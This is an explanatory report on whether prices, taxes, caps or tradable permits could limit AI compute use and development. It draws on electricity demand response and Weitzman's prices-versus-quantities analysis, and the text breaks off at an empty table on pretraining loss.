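# Can prices limit AI use and development? What electricity demand response suggests about compute, access and capability

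## How electricity demand response works and what the AI version would be

Demand response is a change in customers' electricity use in response to a price, a payment or a request. Power companies rely on it when demand nears the limit of what their plants and lines can supply. Some charge more during those hours, and others pay customers to switch equipment off. British suppliers have offered cheap night-time electricity for heating since the 1970s, and millions of households and firms in the United States now take part in demand response programmes.

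Like electricity suppliers, companies that train AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, own or rent expensive equipment that runs short at busy times, and they bill by a metered unit. This raises the question of whether a government or a provider could limit the use of AI, or slow its development, by raising the price of computing power and letting buyers decide what to give up.

Little published work takes up that question directly. Research linking demand response to AI is mostly about electricity. *From Tokens to Energy Flexibility* (2026), for example, models data centres that earn a reward for drawing less power between seven and nine in the evening. The purpose is to relieve the grid, not to limit what AI models can do. Comparing the two cases therefore means combining the economics of taxes and competition, field experiments with electricity prices, the records of power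 programmes, and sales data from the AI market. Most of these sources address other questions, and applying a finding about electricity to AI requires a separate argument.

### Why power systems manage demand

The classic official account is the U.S. Department of Energy's *Benefits of Demand Response in Electricity Markets and Recommendations for Achieving Them* (2006), a report to Congress. Electricity is hard to store, so supply has to match demand from moment to moment. Demand can also change quickly, and a mismatch can threaten the grid over a very large area within seconds. On top of that, plants and lines take years to build and last for decades, so utilities commit to capacity long before they know how much of it they will need. (Batteries have become much cheaper since 2006, which eases the storage problem.)

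Utilities build some capacity that they need for only a few hours a year. In Ontario in 2006, demand exceeded 25,000 megawatts in only 32 hours and peaked at just over 27,000. Roughly 2,000 megawatts of capacity was needed only during those hours. If customers had reliably used a little less electricity then, the province could have done without that capacity.

Most customers had no reason to cut their electricity use at peak times because, as the Department of Energy pointed out, they paid a flat rate that reflected average costs. The rate was the same at three in the morning as on the hottest afternoon of the summer.

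### Varying the price, or paying for a cut

Some programmes change the price of electricity. Under time-of-use pricing, the utility publishes a schedule in advance that charges more in busy hours than in quiet ones. Ontario moved most of its customers to such a schedule, with a busy-hour rate about twice the quiet-hour rate. Under real-time pricing, the rate follows the wholesale market, typically changing every hour, and customers learn it a day or an hour ahead. Under critical-peak pricing, customers pay time-of-use rates for most of the year, but the utility replaces the usual peak rate with a much higher one when supply is very tight. Under all of these schemes, customers can choose to pay the higher price rather than use less electricity.

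The other group of programmes pays customers to use less when the operator asks. With direct load control, the operator remotely turns down a household's air conditioner or water heater. Large factories more often take interruptible service, where they get a discount for promising to cut back in an emergency and sometimes pay a penalty if they do not. Some programmes let customers bid their reductions into the wholesale market, much as a power plant bids its output. Most of these payments depend on a baseline, an estimate of what the customer would have used otherwise, because meters cannot measure electricity that was not used.

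Hourly pricing requires a meter that records use by the hour, and these were rare for a long time. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *2025 Assessment of Demand Response and Advanced Metering* (2025) reports that the United States had 6.7 million of them in 2007 and 128.4 million in 2023, about 77% of all meters. In 2023, about 18.2 million customers were on time-varying prices and 10.6 million were in payment programmes. Wholesale markets had 33,272 megawatts of demand response in 2024, enough to meet about 6.5% of peak demand if operators called on all of it and every participant delivered.

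Operators usually get less on the day. During a heat wave in June 2025, PJM, a grid operator in the eastern United States, used demand response to take more than 4,000 megawatts off its peaks, when demand reached about 162,000. That is a cut of around 2.5%, which is enough to cover a 2% shortfall. In August 2025, PJM lost a substation near Baltimore and faced having to cut off as much as 1,200 megawatts of customers' demand. Demand response reduced demand by 230 megawatts, and PJM says this and a lower voltage kept the actual loss to 20 megawatts for 28 minutes.

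### How much a price changes use

Economists measure how buyers respond to price changes with the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price rises by 1%. It is almost always negative. At an elasticity of −0.1, a 1% price rise cuts purchases by 0.1%. Demand is "inelastic" when the elasticity is between 0 and −1, so that quantity changes by a smaller percentage than price does.

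For larger price changes, a convenient formula treats the elasticity, e, as constant:

Q = Q₀ × (P/P₀)^e

Here Q₀ and P₀ are the quantity and price before the change, and Q and P are the quantity and price after it. A 20% surcharge makes P/P₀ equal to 1.2. If e is −0.1, Q/Q₀ is 1.2 to the power −0.1, or 0.982, so use falls by about 2%. If e is −1.1, Q/Q₀ is 0.818, so use falls by about 18%.

Solving the same formula for price gives the increase needed for a given cut in use: P/P₀ = (Q/Q₀)^(1/e). To halve use, the price has to rise by a factor of 2^(1/|e|), which grows very fast as demand becomes less elastic.

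| Elasticity | Fall in use after a 20% surcharge | Price rise needed to halve use | Buyers' total spending once use has halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | about 2% | 1,024-fold | 512 times as much |
| −0.5 | about 9% | fourfold | twice as much |
| −1.1 | about 18% | 1.9-fold | about 6% less |

The 1,024 figure means that if demand really is that inelastic, no surcharge of a plausible size will come near to halving use. It is not a forecast, because an elasticity estimated from ordinary price changes will not hold over a thousandfold rise, and buyers would run out of money or find something else long before prices rose that far. The spending column shows that when demand is inelastic, a higher price makes buyers spend more in total, so a surcharge would be a good way to raise money but would do little to restrain use.

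Elasticity also depends on how long buyers have to adjust. When petrol prices jump, a driver still fills the tank that week, but after several years of high prices may have bought a more efficient car or started sharing lifts. Long-run elasticity is therefore usually larger than short-run elasticity, and an estimate from the first weeks after a price change may understate the long-run response.

Much of the adjustment is substitution, where buyers replace the more expensive option with another. An electricity customer can run the washing machine at midnight instead of in the evening, or start a generator in the yard. Whether a response counts as success depends on the purpose of the price. Both help a grid operator who needs to lower demand at six in the evening, but the midnight wash uses as much electricity as an evening one, so it doesn't reduce total energy use.

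### What the AI version would price

The AI counterpart of electricity is compute, the computing work used to train, study and run AI models. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) describes training as the process by which a model learns from very large amounts of data. Inference is the use of the trained model to do a job, such as answering a request. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "unbelievable" might become "un", "believe" and "able". AI companies often charge by the token, so they already meter inference much as utilities meter electricity.

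A price could fall on the chips, on the operations they perform, or on the tokens that come out. These units are related. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for the research organisation Epoch AI, convert operations into money like this:

cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

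Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the developer achieves. At 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, a training run of 10²⁴ operations on chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second needs about 1.1 million chip-hours and costs about $2.2 million. These inputs are all within the ranges that Denain and Wu assume. If the developer raises utilisation to 35%, the same run takes 29% fewer chip-hours. This would reduce a charge on chip-hours by the same proportion but would not change a charge on operations.

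Who pays depends on which activity the price targets. AI developers pay for research compute, which they use for experiments and training rather than for serving customers. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs that produce released models took only 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. For two much smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were 12.3% and 22.6%. These spending estimates have wide error bars and cover only three companies. Still, a charge on final training runs alone would probably miss most of what developers spend on improving models.

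A charge on research compute could reach some developers through their suppliers. According to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their compute from cloud companies, so a tax on those companies might raise the developers' rent. But Google DeepMind's parent company owns chips and decides how many the laboratory gets.

AI most resembles electricity in the market for inference, where the buyers are the people and firms that pay to use a model. Zhu (2026), in *Spot Markets for AI Inference*, starts from the fact that nobody can store an unused chip-hour and sell it later. Demand follows the working day, and on one public marketplace the busiest hour carries 2.6 times as many tokens as the quietest. Loading a model onto more chips can take minutes, which is too slow for a sudden surge, so providers keep enough chips for peak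 demand and leave some idle the rest of the time, as Ontario did with its power plants.

AI providers already charge less for work that can wait. On a large service that passes requests on to many providers, Zhu found that the median price for such work was half the standard price, and the median price for priority service was double. These discounts stay the same whether the chips are busy or idle, so they are cruder than a time-of-use schedule. DeepSeek (2026), however, has charged half as much in quiet hours as in busy ones since August.

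A state could instead set the price by taxing compute or its use. One option in *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) is a tax on the number of operations each company performs. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) list developers, firms that deploy models and data centre owners as possible taxpayers.

The two cases differ most in their aim. A provider that charges more at noon wants to move use to another hour and fill its idle chips. Zhu simulated a week on a fleet of 512 chips and let the price of deferrable work vary with how busy the fleet was. Compared with fixed half-price discounts, the provider's profit rose by 7.4% and the fleet completed more deferrable work. A pricing scheme that closely resembles demand response increased that kind of AI use. A government that wanted to reduce total use would also have to keep prices high in quiet hours.

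A third possible aim is to keep capability, meaning what a model can do, below some level. Demand response has no equivalent aim. A peak in electricity demand passes within the day, but a model stays trained. Raising the price after training can restrict who uses the model but cannot undo the training.

### Six conditions for a price limit

Whichever aim a price serves, its power to limit AI rests on six conditions.

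1. The metered unit tracks the harm. A megawatt at the peak hour is the very thing that strains a grid. For AI, the number of chips, operations or tokens would have to rise and fall with whatever people are worried about.
2. A partial reduction is enough. A price leaves some buyers willing to pay, so it suits a problem that shrinks as use shrinks. It suits a problem that a single buyer can cause much less well.
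3. Buyers see the price and understand it, early enough to change what they do.
4. They bear it themselves. An employee whose firm pays the bill, or a developer whose investors cover its losses, may have little reason to economise.
5. They have no easy substitute that escapes the charge. For a factory this might be its own generator. For a buyer of AI it might be a provider in another country, or an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it.
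6. Their demand does not depend on what rivals buy. A household does not run its dryer because the neighbours are running theirs, but an AI developer may buy compute precisely because a competitor has just done so.

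## Taxes and caps on AI: what economic theory predicts

The usual economic argument for taxing a harmful activity assumes that each unit of it does about the same harm. That is roughly true of the electricity an AI data centre uses, but much less true of the compute used to make a model more capable. Economists also have a test, published in 1974, for whether a government should set a price or limit the quantity directly. Under this test, a limit is better where a small overshoot could be disastrous.

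### Charging for harm

An externality is a cost that an activity imposes on people who have no part in it. In 1920, the economist Arthur Pigou used factory smoke as an example. The factory pays for its coal and workers but not for dirtying its neighbours' air, so it produces more than it would if it had to pay for that harm too. A Pigouvian tax adds the missing cost to the price, at a rate equal to the harm that one more unit does to other people.

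Suppose an hour on an AI chip costs $2 to supply and does 50 cents of harm to people living near the data centre. A 50-cent tax raises the price to $2.50. A buyer who gets $3 of value from the hour still buys it, but a buyer who gets $2.20 of value doesn't. This is the better outcome, because the second buyer's hour would have done 50 cents of harm for a gain of 20 cents. To set the tax, the government needs to know how much harm an hour does, but not how much each buyer values it.

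Faivre and Cen describe three ways a developer might respond to a tax on the electricity its AI uses. It could use less electricity, for instance by designing models to give shorter answers. It could switch to more efficient algorithms. Or it could raise its prices, so its customers buy less. All three help the grid, provided that whatever the developer or its customers use instead doesn't do as much damage elsewhere.

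A tax of this kind can be correct and still be too small to slow AI down much. *AI Cap-and-Trade* reviews a proposal by Hebous and Vernon-Lin (2024) to charge data centres 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour for their carbon emissions and air pollution. If a chip and its cooling draw about 1.4 kilowatts, the tax would add about 7 cents to the $2 price of renting the chip for an hour, an increase of less than 4%. Even at an elasticity of −1.1, use would fall by only about 4%, though the tax might cover the cost of the pollution.

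Risks from new capabilities fit the theory less well than harm from smoke, where the tenth chimney does about as much damage as the first. An early proposal would have taxed each training run according to the size of the model and the amount of data. One objection was that the first company to reach a new level of capability adds much more risk than the companies that follow. A second company that trains a similar model a year later may still use as much data and owe as much tax.

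The objection is overstated if followers add risks of their own, by giving more people access to a dangerous model or by pushing the leader to hurry. Even so, the tax would have to depend on what other developers have already built. A government could tax only the amount by which a new model's capability exceeds that of the best existing model. It would then need a way to measure capability, and compute is a poor measure.

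A Pigouvian tax would also need a rate, which depends on estimates of the expected harm from frontier models that Faivre and Cen call inherently speculative. If a training run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing $10 trillion of damage, the tax on it is $1 billion, but if the chance is 1 in a million, the tax falls to $10 million. Informed people disagree about the probability by at least this factor of 100, and no experiment is likely to resolve the disagreement in time.

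### Weitzman's test: a price or a cap

A government that can't determine the right price might limit the quantity instead. Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), asked when that is the better choice. With perfect information, the choice doesn't matter because for every cap there is a price that produces the same result. The results differ when the government has to set the price or cap before it knows the costs.

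Weitzman's model concerns the supply of something good, so it represents air pollution, for example, as a supply of clean air. For AI, the good is restraint, meaning compute that developers would otherwise have used. The benefit of restraint is the harm it avoids, and its cost is the value of the work that developers give up.

C'' and B'' are the curvatures of the cost and benefit of restraint. They measure how marginal cost and marginal benefit change as restraint increases. C'' is positive because developers drop their least useful work first, so each further unit of restraint costs more than the last. B'' is negative because the first units of restraint prevent the most harm. When B'' is large and negative, each further unit of shortfall from the target does much more harm than the one before.

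Compute may turn out to be more or less valuable than the government expected. This surprise shifts the marginal cost of restraint up or down by an amount with mean zero and variance s². Under a cap, restraint stays the same and developers absorb the difference in cost. Under a tax, developers compare the tax with the new value of compute, so restraint changes by that shift divided by C''.

That flexibility saves money, because developers hold back less when restraint is expensive and more when it is cheap. The average saving is s²/(2C''). But the amount of restraint is now unpredictable, and a shortfall does more harm than an equal surplus prevents. The average loss from this is −B''s²/(2C''²). Subtracting the loss from the saving gives Weitzman's result:

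advantage of a price = s²(B'' + C'') / (2C''²)

With C'' set at 2, the saving is always s²/4, and everything depends on B'':

| Curvature of the harm avoided (B'') | Saving from flexibility | Loss from unpredictable restraint | Advantage of a price | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | s²/4 | s²/8 | +s²/8 | Price |
| −6 | s²/4 | 3s²/4 | −s²/2 | Cap |

Suppose the marginal cost of restraint turns out to be one unit higher than expected. Under the tax, developers hold back half a unit less than planned. The saving outweighs the added harm if harm rises gradually, but if it rises steeply, the added harm is three times the saving.

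Weitzman gives the example of a rescue operation that needs a certain number of flights. A government could announce a price per flight and let airlines decide how many to offer, which would select the cheapest planes. But this would be foolish, because getting too few planes would be disastrous. Power systems similarly use time-of-use prices for ordinary peaks and direct load control for emergencies.

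### When the harm has a threshold

Suppose a model is fairly harmless below some threshold of compute but could cause a catastrophe above it. The unit of restraint that keeps the model below the threshold is then worth an enormous amount, and further restraint is worth almost nothing. This looks like the second row of the table, with an even more negative B''. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, Calero also prefers hard caps for catastrophic risks, and taxes for unemployment and other harms that grow more smoothly.

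The argument is weaker if nobody knows where the threshold is. If a government thinks it could be anywhere within a hundredfold range of compute, each increase within that range adds slightly to the probability of disaster. Expected harm then rises smoothly, and the cap loses much of its advantage. A cap controls the amount of compute precisely, but this does not make that amount safe if the cap is set above the threshold.

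Another feature of AI shifts the case back towards caps. Weitzman's basic formula treats surprises about cost and surprises about harm as unrelated, but for AI they are probably correlated. A breakthrough that makes a chip-hour more useful to developers may also make it more dangerous, and under a fixed tax developers would respond by buying more compute just as the danger rose. Weitzman covers this case in a footnote, which subtracts the covariance of the two surprises, divided by C'', from the advantage of a price. In the first row of the table, a covariance of s²/4 eliminates that advantage. If the two surprises are equally large, this requires a correlation of only 0.25.

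Prices also perform better relative to separate quotas as the number of independent producers grows, because a single price leads those with low costs to do more of the cutting. With five developers whose cost surprises are unrelated, Weitzman's formula favours a price by s²/10, even when B'' is −6. But the leading AI developers use similar chips and methods, so a surprise for one is likely to be a surprise for all. If the correlation between them is 0.8, the formula again favours the cap, by 0.38s². An electricity supplier with a million households is in a much better position to rely on price, because those households all have different reasons for using power at six o'clock.

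All of these figures come from a quadratic approximation, which assumes smooth curves and surprises small enough to keep everyone near the planned quantity. A real threshold is not a smooth curve, and uncertainty about the value of AI compute is not small. The formula can suggest whether a tax or a cap is better, but it can't be used to set a tax rate. It also covers only one period, while a trained model can be used for longer.

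The formula leaves out some considerations. Weitzman notes that a cap has the advantage when officials can easily check whether someone has exceeded a limit but would struggle to measure the activity continuously. A cap on the size of training runs might be such a case. Faivre and Cen point out that taxes can be easier to enact in the United States, because Congress can pass a tax bill with a simple majority through a process called budget reconciliation, while most other legislation needs a supermajority in the Senate. Tax authorities also already have auditors and records for many AI firms.

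### Different aims need different taxes

Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) reports that American progressives were floating plans ranging from a tax on tokens to an excise tax on data centres' energy. Virginia's legislature approved what Faivre and Cen believe is the first American tax tied directly to the electricity that data centres use. Ramzanali's *34 Ways to Tax AI* (2026) lists options that include chip tariffs, a tax on cloud computing and public ownership of AI companies. The purposes in Ramzanali's summary include raising revenue, making data centres pay for what they cost their neighbours, discouraging layoffs and checking corporate power, but not preventing dangerous capabilities.

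Safety, jobs and revenue call for different taxes. If demand for AI is inelastic, a tax will raise revenue but do little for safety, because people will use almost as much AI as before. A tax meant to protect jobs may need to discourage AI that replaces workers without discouraging AI that helps them. A single tax passed for all three reasons will probably fall short on at least one.

### Safety: limiting research compute

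Calero has a detailed design for slowing AI down, to be kept ready in case it is needed. It covers all research compute, not just final training runs, because most improvements to algorithms come from research outside those runs. Each company would face a yearly cap on its research compute. It would also pay a tax on compute below the cap, starting at a level that spares small firms and rising steeply as the company approaches the limit. A separate cap on individual training runs would stop a company from spending its whole allowance on one very large model.

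A company could earn a higher cap by presenting an approved safety case, a structured argument that it can manage faster progress. This would give it a commercial reason to pay for safety research.

Weitzman's result helps explain why Calero uses both a tax and a cap. The cap covers harms with a threshold, while the tax covers harms that grow gradually, such as change that comes faster than institutions can adapt. The tax also lets companies with the most valuable research continue, and it relieves some pressure because developers will pay more as compute becomes more useful to them. For the same reason, a fixed tax limits compute use less over time, so someone has to keep raising it.

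Calero prefers this to a six-month pause in training. Chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, so developers can make a larger jump than before when it ends. Calero calls this accumulated potential an overhang. A short, early pause may therefore add no time when extra time would be most useful, which is when models are close enough to being dangerous for researchers to study the danger properly. A long slowdown covering that period would add time, but it also builds up an overhang, and breaking the rules becomes cheaper and more rewarding every year.

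Enforcement looks difficult in other ways. A developer could label research as customer service, or split itself into several companies that each stay under the cap. The limit on single training runs exists partly because a very large run is harder to disguise. A cap that restricts only the leading developers would also let their rivals catch up, which Calero concedes is worse for some risks.

A flat tax on tokens would do much less for safety. The worst risks come from more capable models, and a token tax falls on harmless ones too. Mowshowitz's *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy* argues that it may even encourage the wrong kind of model. The piece responds to a proposal for a small tax on each request that a program sends to a language model, intended to discourage people from running models in unattended loops. If the tax were 5 cents per request, a request to a small model that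 used to cost a tenth of a cent would cost 51 times as much, while a 10-cent request to a large model would cost 1.5 times as much. This would make the large model cheaper relative to the small one. Mowshowitz would rather tax training runs, at a rate that climbs faster than their size.

Faivre and Cen also suggest addressing the risks of very large models with a tax on unusually high profits, which would fall on the companies that gain most from building them. They acknowledge that this tax would not put a price on any particular risk. It would therefore give a developer little reason to avoid training a more dangerous model.

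### Permits that companies can trade

Tradable permits combine a cap with a price. The government decides how much of an activity to allow, hands out or sells permits for that amount, and lets companies trade them. A company that can cut back cheaply sells its permits to one that can't.

*AI Cap-and-Trade* applies the idea to inference. It leaves training out, because its authors, Bornstein and Bedi, fear that a cap there would damage research. Their aim is efficiency, which they hope will reduce emissions and help smaller companies compete. Each company would get free allowances according to this formula:

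allowances = recent operations × benchmark energy per operation × adjustment factor

A company that uses less energy per operation than the benchmark can sell its leftover allowances. But a company that performs more operations receives more allowances in later years. The scheme limits energy per operation more than it limits AI use, and total use could keep growing.

Bornstein and Bedi prove that companies in their model use less compute under the scheme. Each company weighs cost against performance, which improves with compute at a diminishing rate. If compute costs a per operation and a permit costs b, the company's use is multiplied by (a/(a + b))^(1/(k + 1)), where k describes how quickly the benefit of more compute diminishes. With k = 1 and a permit that costs as much as the compute, use falls by 29%.

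The number of permits doesn't appear in that expression and determines only whether a company buys or sells them. Only the permit price reduces use, and the model takes that price as given, so a tax of b per operation would have the same effect. The formula also implies an elasticity of −1/(k + 1), which is always between 0 and −1. The proof therefore shows that more expensive compute reduces use in a model that assumes inelastic demand. It doesn't show how much a real permit market would raise the price.

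Trading causes a further problem when the aim is safety. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so it doesn't matter who holds the permit. Calero notes that an operation in a leading developer's research is not interchangeable with one in a start-up. The leader can probably outbid the start-up, in which case trading moves compute to where the risk is greatest. Williams offers some theoretical support in *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities*, which extends Weitzman's model and finds that fixed quotas can beat tradable ones when the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes, even if the exchange rate between permits reflects the expected difference in benefits.

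### Jobs: a tax that follows wages or capability

For unemployment, Calero proposes a capability-gated tax, a tax on model use whose rate rises with the model's capability. Calero assumes that weaker models mostly help people with their work and stronger ones are more likely to replace them, but is less sure about this tax than about the research cap. If job losses depend on total AI use, a flat rate would be better, and if AI doesn't displace workers, the tax isn't needed. Someone would also have to rank models by capability, and the rate couldn't rise too far before buyers who can switch to open-weight models did so.

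Choi and Connell's *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation* addresses the disagreement over whether AI will replace workers or make them more productive. They extend an economic model of automation and find that any fixed policy does badly if it assumes the wrong answer. They propose taxing automation when real wages fall and subsidising it when they rise, which is the only one of the policies they compare that improves welfare in both cases. They would do this through a national sales tax on AI use, with an independent body tying the rate to real wages or to unemployment caused by AI. They would also remove the gap between taxes on labour and capital.

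The rule is attractive to people who disagree about AI's effect on jobs because they don't have to settle the disagreement before adopting it. But the independent body would have the difficult task of separating AI's effect on wages from everything else that affects them. The rule would also be a bad guide to safety, because the government would pay people to use more AI if it raised wages, even if it were becoming more dangerous.

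### Revenue: who should pay, and when

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, ask how governments could raise money if AI did most of the work people do now, which would reduce revenue from wage taxes. In the first of two stages they describe, labour matters less but people still account for most consumption. In the second, autonomous AI systems also use a growing share of resources for their own purposes.

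They distinguish a compute tax from a token tax. A compute tax falls on chips and data centres, so it is a tax on capital, and in the first stage it would discourage useful investment. A token tax can work like an ordinary sales tax if it applies only to final consumers. A household's chatbot subscription would be taxed, but a law firm's subscription and a developer's use of its own models would not. This makes good sense for raising money, but it would limit AI poorly because it deliberately exempts business use and research.

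In the second stage, taxing AI capital becomes the main source of revenue. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting, because a higher tax gives people more this year but leaves less capital to grow for next year. In their simplest model, the best rate is 1 − β, where β is the weight people give to next year's well-being relative to this year's. If β is 0.96, the rate is 4%, and AI capital that would grow by 20% a year untaxed grows by about 15%. A different assumption about people's willingness to wait gives a rate of about 11% and growth of about 7%. In both versions, the government wants AI to keep expanding because its revenue depends on that growth.

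Korinek and Lockwood have doubts about compute taxes as a source of revenue, but they do not consider taxes meant to reduce dangers from AI. They see some role for taxes on technology that replaces workers, where these steer companies towards tools that workers can use. They expect this steering to stop working once labour has lost most of its value.

### The case against a compute tax

The economist Brian Albrecht sets out the objections from public finance in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026), published in the newsletter Economic Forces. Compute is an input to drug discovery, weather forecasting, fraud detection and much else. In a well-known result, Diamond and Mirrlees showed that governments should tax final consumption rather than inputs, because taxing inputs makes the whole economy produce less. Capital can also move or shrink when taxes rise, so much of the burden may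 fall on workers through lower wages, which defeats the purpose if the tax was meant to help them.

Albrecht adds that compute may have beneficial side effects. If one company's experience makes chips cheaper for everybody, or if AI leads to inventions that its developers don't profit from, Pigou's reasoning implies that compute should be subsidized. A tax would also be hard to write into law, because companies could avoid a narrow definition of taxable compute by relabeling what they do, while a broad definition would tax every device with a processor.

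The argument about inputs is convincing against a tax that only aims to raise money, and Korinek and Lockwood rely on the same result. It is weaker against a tax that corrects a harm. Albrecht accepts that a compute tax would slow automation, and he accepts Pigou's principle that the right rate equals the damage. The remaining dispute is about how large the damage is. Albrecht is sceptical of everyone's claims about that, including claims of large benefits, so his argument gives no strong reason to set the rate at zero.

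Defining what counts as AI is a harder problem, though Faivre and Cen offer two ways to reduce it. A government could tax something companies already measure, such as electricity, but this would also tax a lot of harmless computing. Or it could tax companies that advertise their products as AI, which would reward them for not mentioning it.

*Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, a paper from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, stresses the economic cost of slower growth. Forecasters expect American labour productivity to rise by 1.4% a year until 2035, compared with more than 3% in many years of the 1960s, and ITIF argues that AI could help close the gap. ITIF also doubts that AI will shrink the tax base, because it calculates that labour's share of income would have to fall by five percentage points in a single year before tax revenue declined.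 Nothing close to that has happened in the past 73 years. It estimates that at most 8% of jobs are at high risk of automation.

History is a reasonable guide if AI resembles earlier technologies. But Korinek and Lockwood consider machines that can do virtually all valuable work, and 73 years of data offer little evidence about those. Korinek and Lockwood also don't show that such machines are coming. Choi and Connell's rule would suit ITIF better than it might expect, because the rule produces a subsidy if ITIF is right that AI raises wages.

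Critics also tend to compare a compute tax with a neutral tax system, which the United States doesn't have. Brookings' *The tax code already has an AI policy* explains that the code encourages companies to build AI data centres with debt by subsidising their borrowing. Albrecht himself cites the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's point that a firm with 1,000 workers pays more tax than one earning the same revenue with 1,000 machines, and he would fix that before inventing a new tax. Ending such advantages would make AI somewhat more expensive without anyone having to define compute. It would be a modest step, and the result would not depend on how dangerous AI is.

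ITIF's most serious objection is that investment would leave. Companies are already looking at sites in Brazil and Mexico, and the United Arab Emirates wants to become a centre for the industry. This may be acceptable if the harm is local, since a town that loses a data centre also loses the strain on its water and electricity. But relocation would almost entirely defeat a policy aimed at a global risk, because the same training run can take place abroad. *Prices versus quantities across jurisdictions* (Weitzman, 2019) finds that each government acting strategically should still use the original formula to choose between a price and a cap, at least when uncertainties in different places are independent, but using the formula doesn't stop companies from moving. Calero thinks a slowdown would make sense despite Chinese competition only under an international agreement or if the American lead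 were wide enough for the United States to act alone.

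## Which unit to price, and how fast efficiency gains offset a tax

Even a tax that no company could escape by moving abroad would need a unit to charge for. For electricity, the obvious unit is the kilowatt-hour. A kilowatt-hour used at six in the evening puts the same load on the grid whether it runs an oven or a lift, so the utility doesn't need to know what it is used for. A tax on AI could be charged on chip-hours, operations or tokens, but none of these is uniform in this way.

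### Chip-hours

The chip-hour is the easiest unit for an outsider to check, because cloud companies already bill for it and inspectors can count chips. But chips differ widely in speed, so a flat charge per chip-hour would favour whoever had the newest ones.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest that each developer log every job in a database, with its chip-hours, chip type and purpose. The developer would then total the chip-hours, weighted by chip type, and separate research that improves capability from everything else. Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version could verify a slowdown, because companies under pressure would exploit its loopholes, but they think the error could be about 6% with stronger audits.

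*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, even an error of 6% could misclassify almost $600 million of compute every quarter.

A flat charge on all AI chip-hours, if aimed at the leading developers, would also fall largely on other companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half, though their share has been growing.

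### Operations

An operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. A count of operations doesn't depend on chip speed, but it is harder for outsiders to measure than chip-hours. An inspector who knows the chip-hours still has to estimate utilisation, the share of the chips' maximum speed that is actually used. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that developers must work hard just to keep utilisation steady as chips get faster.

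Operations also differ in precision. Developers can save time by calculating with shorter, less precise numbers. In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov notes that Nvidia's Rubin chips run an 8-bit format 4.4 times as fast as a 16-bit one, compared with about twice as fast on older chips. A tax on operations would need an exchange rate between the two formats.

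Lawmakers have nevertheless used operations as a rough measure of capability. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10²⁶ training operations to identify frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. That threshold now looks much too high. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including the later stages of training. Many took far fewer, and some of the models below the threshold advanced the frontier.

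Kaplan attributes most of the growth in capability in recent years to algorithmic progress. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in one training run, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

Nesov suspects that the largest Claude models were exceptions that used more compute, and works through a case where one took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and newer methods are three times as efficient. A developer could then match that model with 10²⁶ operations. Compute would still separate the very strongest models from the rest, but any fixed threshold would soon be out of date.

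Single training runs are also a poor thing to tax because even a high tax on one would add little to a large developer's compute spending. A run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $225 million on the earlier assumptions about chip prices and utilisation. A 100% tax on it would add a little over 2% to Anthropic's quarterly compute spending.

Kaplan also says that compute is perhaps the most important resource for AI research. This is compatible with his other claim, because developers find the methods that make the final run cheap through experiments that use huge amounts of compute. They also use huge amounts to generate training data and for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. The size of one run is therefore a poor guide to the resulting model, but a developer short of compute would probably find fewer improvements. If so, a tax should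 cover all research compute, as Calero proposed, even though one experiment may lead nowhere and another may halve the cost of the next model.

### Tokens

A token tax would be easy to collect from providers that already bill by the token, but it would miss anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware.

A token is a poor measure of the work done. In *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), Zhu assembled 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. The price of an unchanged model fell by 0.10 log points a year (about 10%), while quality-adjusted prices fell by 0.73 log points (about 52%). The price of a completed task stopped falling because newer models that reason at length before answering used enough extra tokens to offset the lower price per token.

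A flat tax per token would cost most for models that write a lot, even when the work is harmless. A firm summarising its old contracts might use millions of tokens, while someone looking for a way into a hospital's computers might need far fewer.

### Measuring capability directly

If compute is such a weak guide to capability, a government could try to charge for capability itself. One possible measure is pretraining loss, the error a model makes in predicting text after the first stage of training. Lower loss generally means a better model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed this measure for a different purpose, setting limits that developers would agree not to cross.

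Kaplan finds loss useful for research but objects to basing a limit on it, and his figures would also be a reason not to tax it. Loss doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, which happens after it is measured. 机器之心 reported the scores below, which come from Anthropic's own version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
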